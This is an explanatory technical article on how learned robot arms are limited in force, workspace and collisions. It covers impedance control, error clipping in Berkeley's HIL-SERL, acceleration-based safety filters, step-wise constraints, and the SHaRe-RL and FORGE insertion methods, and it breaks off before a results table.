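# Force, workspace and collision limits for robot arms that learn in the real world

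## How a learned robot arm is controlled and where limits go

A robot arm is a chain of motor-driven joints with a gripper or tool, the end effector, at its tip. Factories have long programmed these arms point by point, so an engineer knows before the first run where the arm will go. Laboratories, and more recently companies, also let arms learn their movements by trial and error on real hardware. An arm that learns this way makes movements nobody planned, so it may hit the table, press on a connector until the pins bend, or drift out of the area set aside for it. Its operators therefore limit how hard it may push, where it may go and what it may touch, both during training and when the arm later does its job.

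Some of these limits are lines in the training program that lower a score, and others are circuits that cut power to the motors. Whether a limit holds depends mostly on where it sits in the control system and what that part of the system can measure.

### From camera image to motor torque

Suppose an arm has to push a plug into a socket. A camera captures an image, and sensors in the joints measure the joint angles. The policy, which is the learned program, uses these observations to compute a setpoint, the position the end effector should move to next. It sends the setpoint to a low-level controller rather than driving the motors itself. The controller is a much faster program that compares the setpoint with the arm's actual position and computes a torque, or turning force, for each motor.

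The two programs run at very different speeds. In *Learning Robotic Manipulation Skills Using an Adaptive Force-Impedance Action Space*, Ulmer, Aljalbout and colleagues (2021) issued high-level commands 20 times a second and ran the controller 1,000 times a second, or 50 times per command. An arm moving at half a metre per second travels 25 millimetres between commands. If it hits something on the way, only the controller and whatever lies below it can respond before the next command.

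The robot maker's own protective stop is at the bottom of the chain and halts the arm when, for example, a joint leaves its permitted range. In *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement*, Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues (2026) ran a publicly available target-reaching policy on a Kinova Gen3, an arm with seven joints. The policy had always started from one posture in training. When the researchers started it from the manufacturer's default posture instead, it drove a joint past its limit. The hardware then shut the arm down, which ended the task.

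The policy in that experiment came from reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward, such as 1 if the plug ends up in the socket and 0 if it does not. The training program adjusts the policy to increase its expected total reward. Finding better actions requires trying some whose results cannot be predicted, and this exploration causes much of the physical trouble. It is usually done by adding random noise to the commands. Ibarz, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a review of several years of robot experiments at Google and elsewhere, warn that noise drawn afresh at every step makes the motion jerky and can damage gearboxes and motors. Using noise that changes slowly, or a filter that smooths the commands, reduces the jerkiness but does not prevent collisions, since a smooth path can still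 run into a wall.

Hard pushing has a different cause. Early in training, a policy can place the setpoint inside a solid object. The arm cannot reach it, but the controller keeps driving the arm toward it. *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks*, a survey by Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2025), says that tracking a position and regulating a force directly conflict once the arm is in contact. The size of the force depends on the controller.

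### The spring between the arm and its setpoint

Most of the arms in this field use impedance control or a close relative of it. The controller makes the end effector behave as if a spring and a damper connected it to the setpoint:

F = K (p − x) + D (ṗ − ẋ)

Here p is the setpoint and x the actual position, so p − x is the position error. The dotted terms are the corresponding velocities. K is the stiffness of the virtual spring, D is the damping, and F is the force the controller commands at the end effector. The controller uses the arm's geometry to convert F into motor torques (τ = JᵀF, where the matrix J relates joint speeds to end-effector speed), then adds the torques needed to support the arm's own weight.

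Suppose the stiffness is 1,000 newtons per metre and the setpoint is 20 millimetres below a tabletop. Once the gripper rests on the table, the velocity terms are zero and the controller presses down with 1,000 × 0.02 = 20 newtons, about the weight of a two-kilogram bag of flour. If the policy moves the setpoint to 50 millimetres below the surface, the force rises to 50 newtons, although the gripper has not visibly moved. Halving either the stiffness or the gap between the gripper and the setpoint halves the force. Some systems limit the gap directly. HIL-SERL, a training system from Berkeley, clips the position error before the controller multiplies it by the stiffness.

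The formula gives the force that the controller commands, but not the peak force at impact, when the table stops the arm's moving mass. The stiffness K can also vary. In the controller that Ulmer and colleagues built, stiffness rises with the tracking error and otherwise relaxes steadily, so the arm is soft by default and stiffens when a wiping motion requires it. This saves energy and makes many accidental contacts gentler. But if an unexpected obstacle holds the arm back, the error persists and the arm stiffens against the obstacle unless the designer also bounds K.

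### What there is to limit

A force limit of 20 newtons can allow harmless or destructive contact, depending on the area the force acts on. Twenty newtons spread over a rubber pad of four square centimetres produces a pressure of 50 kilopascals. The same force through a screw tip of one square millimetre produces 20 megapascals, four hundred times as much. Because pressure dents surfaces and bruises skin, the international limits for contact with people cover both force and pressure.

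Speed and energy matter before contact, and force matters during it. A moving mass m at speed v carries the energy ½mv², so doubling the speed quadruples the energy. If the object it hits gives way like a spring of stiffness k, and the motors add nothing, the peak force is v√(mk). Three kilograms moving at a quarter of a metre per second produce about 14 newtons against soft padding (k = 1,000 newtons per metre) and about 137 newtons against something a hundred times stiffer. A speed limit therefore translates into a force limit only if one knows what the arm will hit. It also does not limit the force of slow pressing, as the tabletop example shows, because the force can be anything even when the speed is zero.

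Motor torque is also a poor stand-in for contact force. A joint that delivers 10 newton-metres pushes with 20 newtons at the end of a half-metre lever and 100 newtons at a tenth of a metre, so a folded arm can push harder than a stretched one within the same torque limit. A workspace boundary, a region the arm may not leave, limits where contact can happen but not how hard it is. Zhang and colleagues therefore describe safe contact as an envelope over time, with bounds on the size of the force, its rate of change and its impulse (force multiplied by duration), and with separate limits for fragile surfaces and no-touch zones.

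### Where a limit can sit

Limits can be placed at seven points, and a limit at any one of them leaves some hazards uncovered. In the table, "safety-rated function" means a protective function, such as a monitored stop, that its maker has built and certified to a stated reliability, so an automatic shutdown without that certification doesn't qualify.

| Place | What it works from | What gets past it |
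|---|---|---|
| Reward | Anything the designer measures during training | Single bad actions; situations absent from training |
| Set of allowed actions | A geometric model of robot and surroundings | Objects missing from the model; the force of a permitted contact |
| Safety filter | A model of the arm, its measured state, sometimes distances to obstacles | Errors in the model; moments when limits conflict |
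| Low-level controller | Joint angles and speeds, sometimes measured force | What the arm is touching, and how fragile it is |
| Safety-rated functions | A few monitored quantities, such as joint position or speed | Damage done within the certified limits |
| Mechanics of the arm and workcell | No measurement at all: soft joints yield, bin walls hold objects in | Sustained pushing beyond what the soft parts absorb |
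| Person with a stop button | The whole scene and its purpose | Fast events; forces that do not show; lapses of attention |

Restricting the allowed actions is the simplest of these where the surroundings are known. For grasping from a bin, Ibarz and colleagues describe a program that samples candidate actions and rejects those that would leave the volume above the bin or violate the arm's geometry. The program's model contains no loose objects, so a force sensor at the wrist stops the motion on impact. The learning algorithm receives the result as an action that was cut short. Ibarz and colleagues consider the combination workable for slow tasks. They also report that having one operator watch one robot, ready to press a stop button, is effective but tedious, and that this stops working when several robots run around the clock.

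A safety filter checks the policy's command and changes or rejects it before it reaches the motors. The one that Muraccioli and colleagues placed on the Kinova arm works on accelerations, a thousand times a second. For a joint at angle q with an upper limit q₊ it requires

q̈ ≤ −λq̇ + (λ²/4ζ²)(q₊ − q)

where λ and ζ set how early the braking begins. With λ = 10 and ζ = 1, a joint turning at 0.5 radians per second may still speed up when it is half a radian from its limit. At a tenth of a radian the right-hand side is −2.5, so the joint must brake. Similar inequalities cover joint speed, torque and collisions of the arm with itself, and at each step the filter finds the command closest to the policy's that satisfies all of them. From the posture that had caused the shutdown, the filtered arm stayed within its limits. In ordinary reaching the researchers found no measurable loss of accuracy.

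The guarantee depends on an adequate model of the robot and on there being a command that meets every limit at once. Both assumptions failed at times when the same group put the filter on a walking humanoid, a harder case than a bolted-down arm. The filter eliminated violations in simulation, where the model was nearly exact, but on the real robot it cut them from about 10 per second to 0.8. On simulated rough ground, the limits sometimes conflicted. The filter then either damped the joints or let the policy's command through with only the torque capped, which dropped the other limits. The constraints on the Kinova also don't include contact force, so an arm using this filter could still press hard enough to destroy a part while staying within its torque limits.

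Zhang and colleagues sort such mechanisms by the layer that contains them (planning, low-level control, or a single end-to-end model) and by the space in which the limit is expressed. Task-space limits apply to the end effector's position and force, joint-space limits to angles and torques, and policy-space limits to the learning objective. Limits set in only one space commonly leave a gap. Joint limits protect the robot but may not protect the workpiece, and meeting a task-space limit may require a posture that the joints cannot reach.

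### Penalties, averages and limits at every step

The weakest form of limit is the penalty, a deduction from the reward for unsafe behaviour, because unsafe behaviour can still earn more reward overall. If a successful insertion earns 1 point and each newton above 10 deducts 0.01, an insertion at 60 newtons still earns half a point, more than giving up would. A larger penalty may produce a policy that avoids contact altogether, and Ibarz and colleagues report that the weights need careful tuning.

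A constrained Markov decision process replaces the price with a budget. The designer defines a cost Cₜ for each time step t, separate from the reward, and asks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those that satisfy

E[ Σₜ γᵗ Cₜ ] ≤ d

E is the average over all the attempts that the policy might make, γ is a discount factor that makes later costs count for less, and d is the budget. Many training programs solve this by subtracting λ times the excess cost from the reward, raising the multiplier λ while the policy is over budget and lowering it when the policy is under. In practice, then, the budget often comes down to a penalty that tunes itself. Most methods of this family limit accumulated cost, as *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) observes. Zhao, He and colleagues (2023), in *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, argue that many physical limits are not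 of that kind, and they define a stricter problem in which the policy must satisfy

Cₜ ≤ w for every step t

with w as the limit for a single step.

A policy can meet an average force limit and still break a part. Suppose the part breaks at 40 newtons and the limit is an average peak force of 10 newtons per attempt, with each peak counted once and without discounting. If the policy inserts the part 99 times at 9 newtons and then once at 60, the average is (99 × 9 + 60) / 100 = 9.51 newtons. This is within the limit, but the hundredth attempt breaks the part. A step-wise limit of 40 newtons would have ruled out that attempt.

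Defining the cost as the number of breakages, with a budget of zero, would close the gap on paper. But the training program can only estimate the average from attempts it has made, and a hundred attempts without a breakage are still compatible with a true rate of nearly 3 per cent. Methods also differ in when the limit begins to hold. Zhao and colleagues separate those that aim at safety once the policy has converged from those that keep every intermediate policy safe as well. The first kind may be enough in simulation, but on a real arm the parts break during training.

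A force limit is harder to enforce at every step than a limit on a controller setting, as *Constraint-Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Variable Impedance Control in Contact-Rich Robotic Insertion* (He and Deng, 2026) shows in simulation. Its policy for inserting a peg at an angle requests a controller gain, which sets how stiffly the arm follows its setpoint. Each task has a permitted range of gains and a maximum force. The controller adjusts every requested gain to fall within the permitted range before applying it, so the gain cannot leave that range. It cannot bound the force in the same way, because force depends on friction, misalignment and the state of the contact as well as on the command. Instead, the policy receives the force limit as an input and learns to stay within it. It completed 85.8 per cent of insertions without exceeding the limit, against 50.1 per cent for a controller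 with a fixed mid-range gain. About one attempt in seven still failed or exceeded the limit.

*Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, a survey by Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), distinguishes three grades of support: formal (a proof under stated assumptions), statistical (a bound on the probability of failure) and empirical (observed results). In these terms, the bound on the gain has formal support, while compliance with the force limit has empirical support. The survey also sorts mechanisms by whether they act in planning, in generating actions or during execution. Kim, Park and colleagues stress that evidence from one stage does not carry over to another, so verifying a plan does not show that the contact will be safe.

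That warning applies strongly to vision-language-action models, large models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. An operator can tell such a model not to exceed 5 newtons on a cable, but Zhang and colleagues knew of no published study showing that such an instruction alone reduces measured force violations on a real robot. A camera image contains no direct measurement of force, and in the systems they reviewed, the compliant controller or the filter underneath the model still limited how hard the robot pushed.

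## Force caps in Berkeley's HIL-SERL system

HIL-SERL (Human-in-the-Loop Sample-Efficient Robotic Reinforcement Learning) is a training system that a group at the University of California, Berkeley, published in 2024. A person watches the arm while it trains and takes over when it goes wrong. The system limits force in the low-level controller, underneath the learned policy. Later robot-learning software has reused both the controller and the training method.

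In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) used the system on jobs with tight tolerances or fragile parts. One or two arms pushed a memory card and a solid-state drive into a computer motherboard, assembled an IKEA shelf, pressed a panel onto a car dashboard and threaded a timing belt over two pulleys. Nearly all the tasks took 1 to 2.5 hours of training on the real arms, though the timing belt took 6. The finished policies succeeded in all 100 test attempts at each task. The computer started up after the robot assembled the motherboard, and Luo and colleagues report that training did not damage its delicate components. They published success rates and completion times but no contact forces, so the intact parts are the best evidence that the forces stayed tolerable.

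The reward did little to protect those parts. In most tasks, a program that classifies camera images gave the policy a positive reward only when the task was complete, and deducted nothing for pushing hard. A hard push reduced the reward only if it spoiled the attempt, as could happen with the memory card, which tilts in the gripper under slightly too much force. The training program also discounts later rewards, so a quick success earned more than a slow one, which favours fast movement. The finished policies took 5.4 seconds per attempt on average, against 9.6 seconds for policies that learned by imitating people. Protection had to come from the controller, a boundary around the workspace and the person watching.

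### How clipping the position error caps the force

In most of the tasks the policy issues a new setpoint 10 times a second, and an impedance controller tracks it 1,000 times a second. The controller therefore runs 100 cycles on each setpoint. Its equation is the spring and damper described earlier, with two terms added. With e for the position error, meaning the setpoint minus the actual position, it reads

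F = k_p e + k_d ė + F_ff + F_cor

k_p and k_d are the stiffness and damping from before, and ė is the rate at which the error changes. F_ff is a feedforward force that a designer can add regardless of the error. F_cor compensates for Coriolis forces, which arise from the arm's motion.

Luo and colleagues define e the other way round, as the measured position minus the target. With positive stiffness, their equation as written would push the arm away from its target, so a minus sign has to be added somewhere. The cap is unaffected because it uses only the size of e.

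If the setpoint is more than a distance Δ from the end effector, the controller replaces it with a point Δ away before calculating the force. The error then never exceeds Δ, so the spring term never exceeds k_p·Δ.

The damper term depends on how fast the error changes. In a single control cycle the error can at most swing from −Δ to +Δ, a change of 2Δ. A cycle lasts 1/f seconds, where f is the control frequency, so the error changes at a rate of at most 2Δ·f. Adding the two terms gives the cap:

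|k_p e + k_d ė| ≤ k_p·Δ + 2·k_d·Δ·f

The two terms can differ greatly in size. Suppose, for illustration, that the stiffness is 1,000 newtons per metre, the error limit is 1 centimetre, the damping is 40 newton-seconds per metre and f is 1,000 cycles per second. The spring term is then at most 1,000 × 0.01 = 10 newtons, while the damper term is at most 2 × 40 × 0.01 × 1,000 = 800 newtons.

Luo and colleagues describe f only as "the control frequency" and give no numerical gains. A value of 1,000 fits the derivation because the clipping takes place in the fast loop, where the error can change once every millisecond. If f were the policy's rate of 10 per second, the damper term would be only 8 newtons and the whole cap 18 newtons instead of 810.

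The arm is very unlikely to actually push with 800 newtons. The error would have to change by 2 centimetres in a millisecond, or 20 metres per second, which is possible if the setpoint jumps but is faster than the arm can move. With a half-metre lever, a single joint would also have to supply 400 newton-metres, far more than an arm of this size can deliver. The controller also smooths the policy's target before clipping it. If smoothing spreads the same 2-centimetre change over 50 milliseconds, the damper contributes 16 newtons.

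The cap is much tighter for a steady push. When the gripper rests on a table and the setpoint stays fixed below the surface, the error is constant, so the damper adds no force. In the earlier tabletop example, clipping would reduce the push from 50 newtons to 10.

### Why the controller clips the error

The clipping comes from the system's predecessor, SERL, which Luo, Hu and colleagues (2024) presented a few months earlier. SERL trained a Franka Panda, a research arm with seven joints, to insert a component into a circuit board in 20 minutes of practice. The difficulty was that a stiff controller might bend the component's pins, while a soft one might not move it into position quickly.

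Lowering the stiffness would reduce the force, but it would also make the arm less accurate. If friction in the joints resists with 2 newtons, an arm with a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre stops 2 millimetres short of its setpoint, while one with a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre stops 10 millimetres short. Clipping limits only large errors, so the spring stays stiff for small ones, where accuracy matters.

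Another option is to restrict the policy to small steps. Luo and colleagues point out that a circuit board may tolerate so little force that Δ has to be on the order of micrometres. A policy that moved 100 micrometres per command, 10 times a second, would need 100 seconds to cross 10 centimetres, but an attempt at inserting the memory card lasts at most 10 seconds.

The fast loop avoids this problem because it measures the error from the arm's current position. In free space the arm moves toward the clipped setpoint, and the next cycle can move the setpoint slightly further. Over M control cycles the setpoint can advance by M·Δ, so clipping does not block the policy as long as its largest step is no more than that. With M = 100 and Δ = 100 micrometres, the setpoint can advance a centimetre per command. When the gripper meets a table, the arm stops, the clipped setpoint stops advancing, and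 the spring force stays at its limit.

This condition covers only distance, but the clipped spring also has to accelerate the arm. At a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre, an error of 100 micrometres produces a force of 0.1 newtons, which would take 3 seconds to bring a three-kilogram arm up to 0.1 metres per second. A very tight cap can therefore slow the arm in free space as well.

To test the limiter, Luo and colleagues commanded the Panda to move down onto a hard surface and keep going. The controller kept the clipped setpoint close to the arm while the commanded target continued downward. The limiter did not restrict the arm during a fast movement through free space. The published logs record positions, not forces, so the test confirms that the limiter acts on contact but does not show how hard the arm pressed.

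Luo and colleagues also considered using a force sensor for the cap but decided against it because such sensors can be noisy and hard to calibrate. A force threshold alone also doesn't determine how the arm should move to stay within the limit while still allowing the policy to learn. In most HIL-SERL tasks, the policy receives force and torque readings as observations, but the cap doesn't use them.

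An earlier system did use measured force. Vecerik, Hester and colleagues (2017), in *Leveraging Demonstrations for Deep Reinforcement Learning on Robotics Problems with Sparse Rewards*, trained a Sawyer arm at DeepMind to insert a flexible nylon clip into a housing. The policy chose a velocity 5 times a second, and a controller running at 1,000 cycles per second corrected it:

u_control = k_a·u_agent + k_f·f_applied

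Here u_agent is the velocity that the policy outputs, f_applied is the external force on the arm, and the two constants set the sensitivity. When the housing pushes back, its force lowers the commanded velocity. The arm stops when the two terms cancel, so the final force is proportional to the speed that the policy outputs. Vecerik and colleagues also limited how quickly the commanded speed could rise, but still allowed the arm to stop quickly.

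### Forces outside the cap

The HIL-SERL cap limits the force from the spring and damper, but not the force from the arm's momentum at impact. In the earlier estimate, momentum alone produced a peak of about 137 newtons against a hard surface. A 10-newton limit on the spring does little to reduce that first peak, but it keeps the arm from pressing hard on the surface afterwards.

The bound also does not cover the feedforward force or errors in gravity compensation. To avoid such errors, the developers ask users to enter the weight of the wrist cameras before training. If a user leaves out a 300-gram camera, its weight pulls the gripper down with a constant force of about 3 newtons, in addition to the spring's force.

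The force limit is different for contact elsewhere on the arm, because the controller clips the error at the end effector. Ten newtons at a gripper 60 centimetres from a joint's axis correspond to 6 newton-metres at that joint. If the arm catches on a shelf 20 centimetres from the axis, the same torque presses on the shelf with 30 newtons. The Panda's seventh joint also lets the elbow move while the gripper stays still, and the controller manages this motion with separate torques that the formula does not include.

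In the two-arm tasks, each arm has its own controller, so two arms pressing the same panel onto a dashboard can together apply twice the force cap. The cap does not limit how hard the gripper squeezes, because the policy opens and closes the gripper with separate commands.

The cap does not limit pressure either, so a push within it can still damage a fine pin. Unlike He and Deng's simulated policy, the HIL-SERL policy does not receive the limit as an input, so it can learn to push more gently only from its successes and failures.

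Two of the tasks don't use the clipping. In one, the arm whips a single block out of a Jenga tower, and in the other, it flips an object in a pan attached to its end effector. Both need rapid acceleration, so the policy commands two forces and a torque directly, 10 times a second, and the controller converts them into joint torques. Without a position setpoint, there is no position error to clip and no spring to bring the arm to rest at a chosen point. A constant 10 newtons on a three-kilogram arm adds a third of a metre per second during every command, so even a modest force limit would not limit the speed.

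The Jenga and pan-flipping policies both reached 100 successes in 100 attempts after little more than an hour of training. Human corrections were hardly possible, so Luo and colleagues gave the Jenga policy 30 recorded demonstrations instead. In the installation notes for SERL, the developers call the pan-flipping controller "very naive", advise against running it unless the user accepts the risk of damaging the robot, and ask for clear space in front of, above and below the arm.

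### A box around the workspace

A force cap does not keep the arm in its work area, so HIL-SERL adds a workspace boundary in the shape of a box. In HIL-SERL's *Training on Franka Arm Walkthrough*, the developers have the user enter a lower and an upper limit for the gripper's pose before training and check that the resulting box allows safe exploration. A boundary of this kind can work by clipping each coordinate of the setpoint separately:

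p_i ← min(max(p_i, low_i), high_i)

If the box reaches 20 centimetres above the table and the policy outputs a target height of 25, the arm receives 20. Coordinates already inside the box stay unchanged, so the arm can still slide along a face of the box.

The floor of the box can serve as a second force cap. If it lies 5 millimetres below the tabletop, no setpoint can be deeper than that, and a spring of 1,000 newtons per metre can press on the bare table with at most 5 newtons. But the user can't tighten the box so far that it excludes the pose in which the part is fully inserted.

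The arm can still reach everything inside the box, including the fragile motherboard. The limits apply only to the gripper's pose, so the elbow, or a long part in the gripper, can stick out of the box and hit something. The box's straight sides can't follow a slanted fixture beside the work area, so the user has to either leave room for the arm to hit the fixture or give up some usable space.

The user sets the box in the training program's configuration, whereas the force cap, which works by clipping the error, runs in the real-time controller. A pose sent directly to the robot's server therefore bypasses the box but is still subject to the clipping. Joint resets, which return the arm to a stored posture, use a separate position controller that the clipping does not cover, so someone has to make sure that the path back is clear.

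### What human corrections add and cost

During training, an operator sits beside the arm with a SpaceMouse, a knob that can be pushed and twisted in every direction, and can take over at any step. The operator's commands then replace the policy's but go through the same controller, so the force cap still applies. The training program stores each correction both with the initial demonstrations and with the policy's own experience.

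Luo and colleagues advise stepping in when the policy is stuck or heading for a state it cannot recover from. LeRobot, an open-source robotics library, offers the same method with a gamepad. Its *HIL-SERL Real Robot Training Workflow Guide* lists guiding exploration and correcting unsafe behaviour as purposes of intervention.

Operator corrections greatly improve learning. Luo and colleagues also trained policies without corrections, using 200 demonstrations instead of the usual 20 to 30. The memory-card policy succeeded in 48 per cent of attempts and the dashboard policy in none. With corrections, both reached 100 per cent. Pan flipping reached 100 per cent even without corrections. The group did not compare broken parts or near misses with and without an operator, so the value of corrections as a safeguard is unmeasured.

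The operator probably provides only modest protection against sudden contact. A person needs roughly a quarter of a second to react, during which an arm moving at a quarter of a metre per second travels about 6 centimetres. The operator is also supposed to hold back early in training, when the developers typically let the policy move at random for 20 to 30 steps, or 2 to 3 seconds, before guiding the part toward its socket. During those seconds, the box and the force cap provide most of the protection.

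If the operator repeatedly takes over for long stretches and completes the task, the training program overestimates how good the policy's situation was before the takeover, which can make training unstable. An operator who does this out of caution could therefore make the policy worse. The developers recommend short, specific corrections, frequent at first and rare once the policy can succeed unaided.

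People's corrections are also inconsistent. Luo and colleagues give this as one reason imitation did much worse in their comparison, where it succeeded 49.7 per cent of the time on average. Reinforcement learning depends less on the quality of the corrections, because the reward lets the policy improve on what the operator did. But someone still has to supervise the whole training run, and for the cable clip, the dashboard, the timing belt and several other tasks, a person also had to reset the scene by hand between attempts.

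The intervention rate had fallen to zero by the end of training, which is a sign of a competent policy but also means that the operator provides little protection from then on. In tests of the finished policies, people moved the motherboard during an insertion and forced the grippers open mid-task, and the policies recovered by trying again. Such tests bring hands close to a moving arm, and the cap on the spring force was not a safety-rated function.

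### Reuse in later systems

The Berkeley group also released the controller as a separate package for Franka arms. In the package's ROS Index entry, *SERL Franka Controllers*, the developers say its advantage is high stiffness for accuracy "without excess force when in contact". The package includes a script for changing the clipping distances, so a laboratory can set a different cap for each task.

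The cap depends on the fast loop running on time. Franka's control software requires a real-time operating system by default, but the graphics-card software needed for training cannot run on the same computer under such a system. The catalogue entry includes a workaround that turns off the requirement. This is convenient for a small laboratory, but if a cycle is delayed, the controller responds late to a contact.

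*Real-World RL with Franka*, the guide to a later training framework called RLinf, puts the two jobs on separate computers and recommends a real-time system for the one that controls the robot. RLinf's installation script includes the Berkeley controller. The developers report that an arm learned each of two tasks, inserting a peg and plugging in a charger, within an hour of training. RLinf can also train on several arms in parallel, and the SpaceMouse is optional. One person can hardly correct several arms at once, so such a setup relies more on the automatic limits. The Berkeley controller works only with Franka firmware older than version 5.9.0. A laboratory that updates its arm may therefore need a different controller, and has to check whether that one has a force cap.

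Clipping is also used outside Berkeley's own package. CRISP's *Available controllers*, a list of ready-made controllers for a newer Franka arm, includes a very stiff one that its developers consider safe because it clips the error severely. The arithmetic supports this for steady pushing, since the spring's maximum force is its stiffness multiplied by the clipping distance. At 5,000 newtons per metre and 2 millimetres, that is 10 newtons. Clipping does not change the arm's momentum at impact.

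All of these controllers need an arm whose software can set motor torques, and Luo and colleagues expect the clipping to be easy to add to any such arm. Many arms, however, accept only position commands. A laboratory that uses the training method on one of these does not get the force cap and has to rely on whatever limit the manufacturer built in.

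## Force limits for inserting industrial parts

HIL-SERL's clipping puts a single cap on the spring force for a whole task. That cap is hard to choose for connectors, gears and snap-fit buckles, because a part that needs a firm push to go in may break if pushed slightly harder. Three research systems handle this differently. SHaRe-RL lowers the limit when the arm touches something. FORGE gives the policy a force limit as an input and trains it to stay within that limit. CG-RL also gives the policy the limit, and its controller keeps its own gain within a permitted range.

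### Why insertion is hard to limit

The force that seats one part can break another of the same shape. In *FORGE-plus*, Rah and Oh (2026) simulated pushing gears onto a shaft with 0.4 millimetres of clearance. Their policy seated all 256 steel gears. The peak force averaged 36 newtons and exceeded 57 in one attempt out of twenty. The plastic gears had breaking forces that varied around 38 newtons, so the same pushes would have broken many of them. The simulator treats a gear as broken once the contact force exceeds a threshold, so the results show how the problem arises but not how real plastic behaves.

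Friction is usually unknown before the insertion starts. If a peg presses against the side of its hole with 10 newtons, friction resists the insertion with 6 newtons at a coefficient of 0.6 and with 11 newtons at 1.1. A force limit of 8 newtons would therefore allow the peg to slide at the lower coefficient but not at the higher one. He and Deng varied friction over this range in their simulations. They note that thickness, support and clamping also change both the resistance and the load that a joint can bear, even when the material is nominally the same.

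A rising force can also mean either that a clip is about to snap into place or that a peg has wedged at an angle, and pushing harder helps only the clip. Wedging is common in tight holes. *Learning Reflexive Behavior for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (Nguyen, Kim and Lee, 2026) reports 294 failed insertions of a 12-millimetre peg on a real arm, and in 285 of them the peg entered the hole and then jammed.

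Rah and Oh tested what happens if the arm responds to a jam by pressing harder. They made the gear slip in the gripper so that it tilted, then raised the force limit by a quarter at each attempt. With one gripper, this broke 24 of 25 plastic gears. With another, the tilted gear never took the load, so raising the limit didn't break any gears or seat them.

Exploration can do the same damage before the policy has learned anything useful. In one of Rah and Oh's training set-ups, random noise strong enough to break 40 of 64 plastic gears seated only 1 gear in 320. Nine attempts at reinforcement learning with that gripper failed to seat any gears, and they trained the policy to imitate a scripted expert instead.

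### SHaRe-RL: a limit that shrinks on contact

Stranghöner, Hartmann and colleagues (2025), in *SHaRe-RL*, trained a real UR3e, a small industrial arm, to insert Harting connectors with clearances of 0.2 to 0.4 millimetres. The training method closely follows HIL-SERL and starts from 20 demonstrations. Ten times a second, the policy chooses how fast to move the connector sideways and how fast to turn it, while a preset force presses it downward. A controller running 500 times a second converts these commands into forces and torques. Before passing them to the arm, it limits each axis separately:

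F_lim = α(|F_meas|) · F_max

α(F) = α_min + (1 − α_min) · e^(−F/θ)

F_meas is the contact force that the wrist sensor measures along that axis, and F_max is the limit in free space. With no contact, α is 1 and the full limit applies. As the measured force rises, α falls toward its minimum, α_min, and θ sets how quickly it falls.

To find out where the force settles, suppose the arm presses on something rigid and always uses the full limit. Stranghöner and colleagues assume that the measured force then equals the force commanded one step earlier, which gives

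F_next = α(F) · F_max

The force stops changing at the fixed point F*, where F* = α(F*) · F_max. An engineer can choose F* and solve for θ:

θ = F* / ln[ (1 − α_min) / (F*/F_max − α_min) ]

An early version of the system limited force to 7 newtons in free space and 2 newtons in contact. With α_min = 0.2, a value chosen here for illustration, θ is about 0.9 newtons. If the arm first touches the connector with the full 7 newtons, the next limits are 1.40, 2.57, 1.72, 2.22, 1.87 and 2.10 newtons. They alternate below and above the fixed point, getting closer to it each time.

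The force limit settles only if the slope of α at the fixed point, multiplied by F_max, is less than 1 in absolute value. The product is 0.67 in this example. With α_min = 0 and the same two limits, it would be 1.25, and the force limit would end up jumping between roughly 0.1 and 6.5 newtons, making the arm hammer on the connector.

Stranghöner and colleagues describe the force bound as provable, but the proof depends on the rigid-contact assumption, which leaves out the arm's momentum and any delay in the sensor or the controller. In a revised version, they raised the limits to 30 newtons in free space and 5 in contact, and tested a collision with a commanded force of 20 newtons. The measured force took 0.303 seconds, or about 150 controller cycles, to settle within 1 newton of the intended 5, and a brittle part could break in that time. The idealised example comes close to its fixed point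 in six cycles.

The limit also depends on accurate force readings. The noise in the early version's measurements was about 2 newtons in either direction, as large as the contact limit. If the sensor wrongly reads zero during contact, the free-space limit stays active, and if it reads too high in free space, the arm slows unnecessarily. Each axis also has its own limit, so a diagonal push can exceed the limit for a single axis. For example, 2 newtons along each of three axes combine to about 3.5 newtons.

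A constant low limit avoids the switch from a high limit to a low one but makes the task harder. With the adaptive limits, people steering the arm by hand inserted the connector in all 50 trials, taking 6.5 seconds on average. With a fixed limit at the contact value, their success rate fell to 78 per cent and the average time rose to 8.7 seconds.

After three hours of training per run, the early version's policies succeeded in 95 per cent of test attempts, averaged over three runs, and took 5.4 seconds. The revised version reached 100 per cent in 3.5 seconds. It reached 90 per cent with HIL-SERL-style limits instead of the adaptive ones, but the tests had only about 20 attempts each, so that difference could be due to chance.

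These rates cover only part of the assembly. The connector's final snap-in is a separate pressing step that the early version skipped during training, so the policy practised the delicate search for alignment but not the hard push that follows.

### FORGE: a force limit as an input

In *FORGE*, Noseworthy, Tang and colleagues (2024) trained policies entirely in simulation, where mistakes could not damage real parts, and then ran them on a real Franka Panda arm. The main tasks were inserting an 8-millimetre peg, fitting a gear between others and threading a nut onto a bolt. The policy had to search by touch because its estimate of the target position could be off by up to 5 millimetres.

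For each simulated attempt, the training program draws a force threshold F_th between 5 and 10 newtons and gives it to the policy along with the measured force. At every step it deducts a penalty from the reward:

penalty = β · max(0, |F| − F_th)

For the peg, β is 0.2, so a 12-newton contact reduces the reward for that step by 1 when the threshold F_th is 7 newtons. This equals the bonus for completing the insertion. For the gear and the nut, β is 0.05, and the same contact reduces the reward by 0.25. Because the threshold varies during training, an operator can later choose a value for a particular part without retraining the policy. However, exceeding F_th only incurs a penalty, and the controller does not stop the arm at that force.

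The controller has its own, looser limit. Like HIL-SERL's controller, it clips the distance between the setpoint and the end effector. The training program varies the stiffness from 400 to 800 newtons per metre and the maximum distance from 1.6 to 2.5 centimetres. The largest force the controller can command therefore ranges from 400 × 0.016 = 6.4 newtons to 800 × 0.025 = 20 newtons.

The policy does not receive these settings in the three main tasks. A setpoint 1.5 centimetres inside a surface produces 6 newtons with the softest spring and 12 with the stiffest, so the policy has to use the measured force to judge how far it can move the setpoint. The simulator also subtracts up to 5 newtons from the commanded force along each axis to imitate friction in the robot's joints, which teaches the policy to command more force when the arm does not respond.

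Noseworthy and colleagues compared FORGE with IndustReal, an earlier method for training assembly policies in simulation. IndustReal's policies receive no force measurements. They also trained a version of FORGE without the force penalty and ran it with a low spring stiffness of 400 newtons per metre. Each row in the table covers 45 attempts on the real arm. The last column shows the average of the highest force from each attempt.

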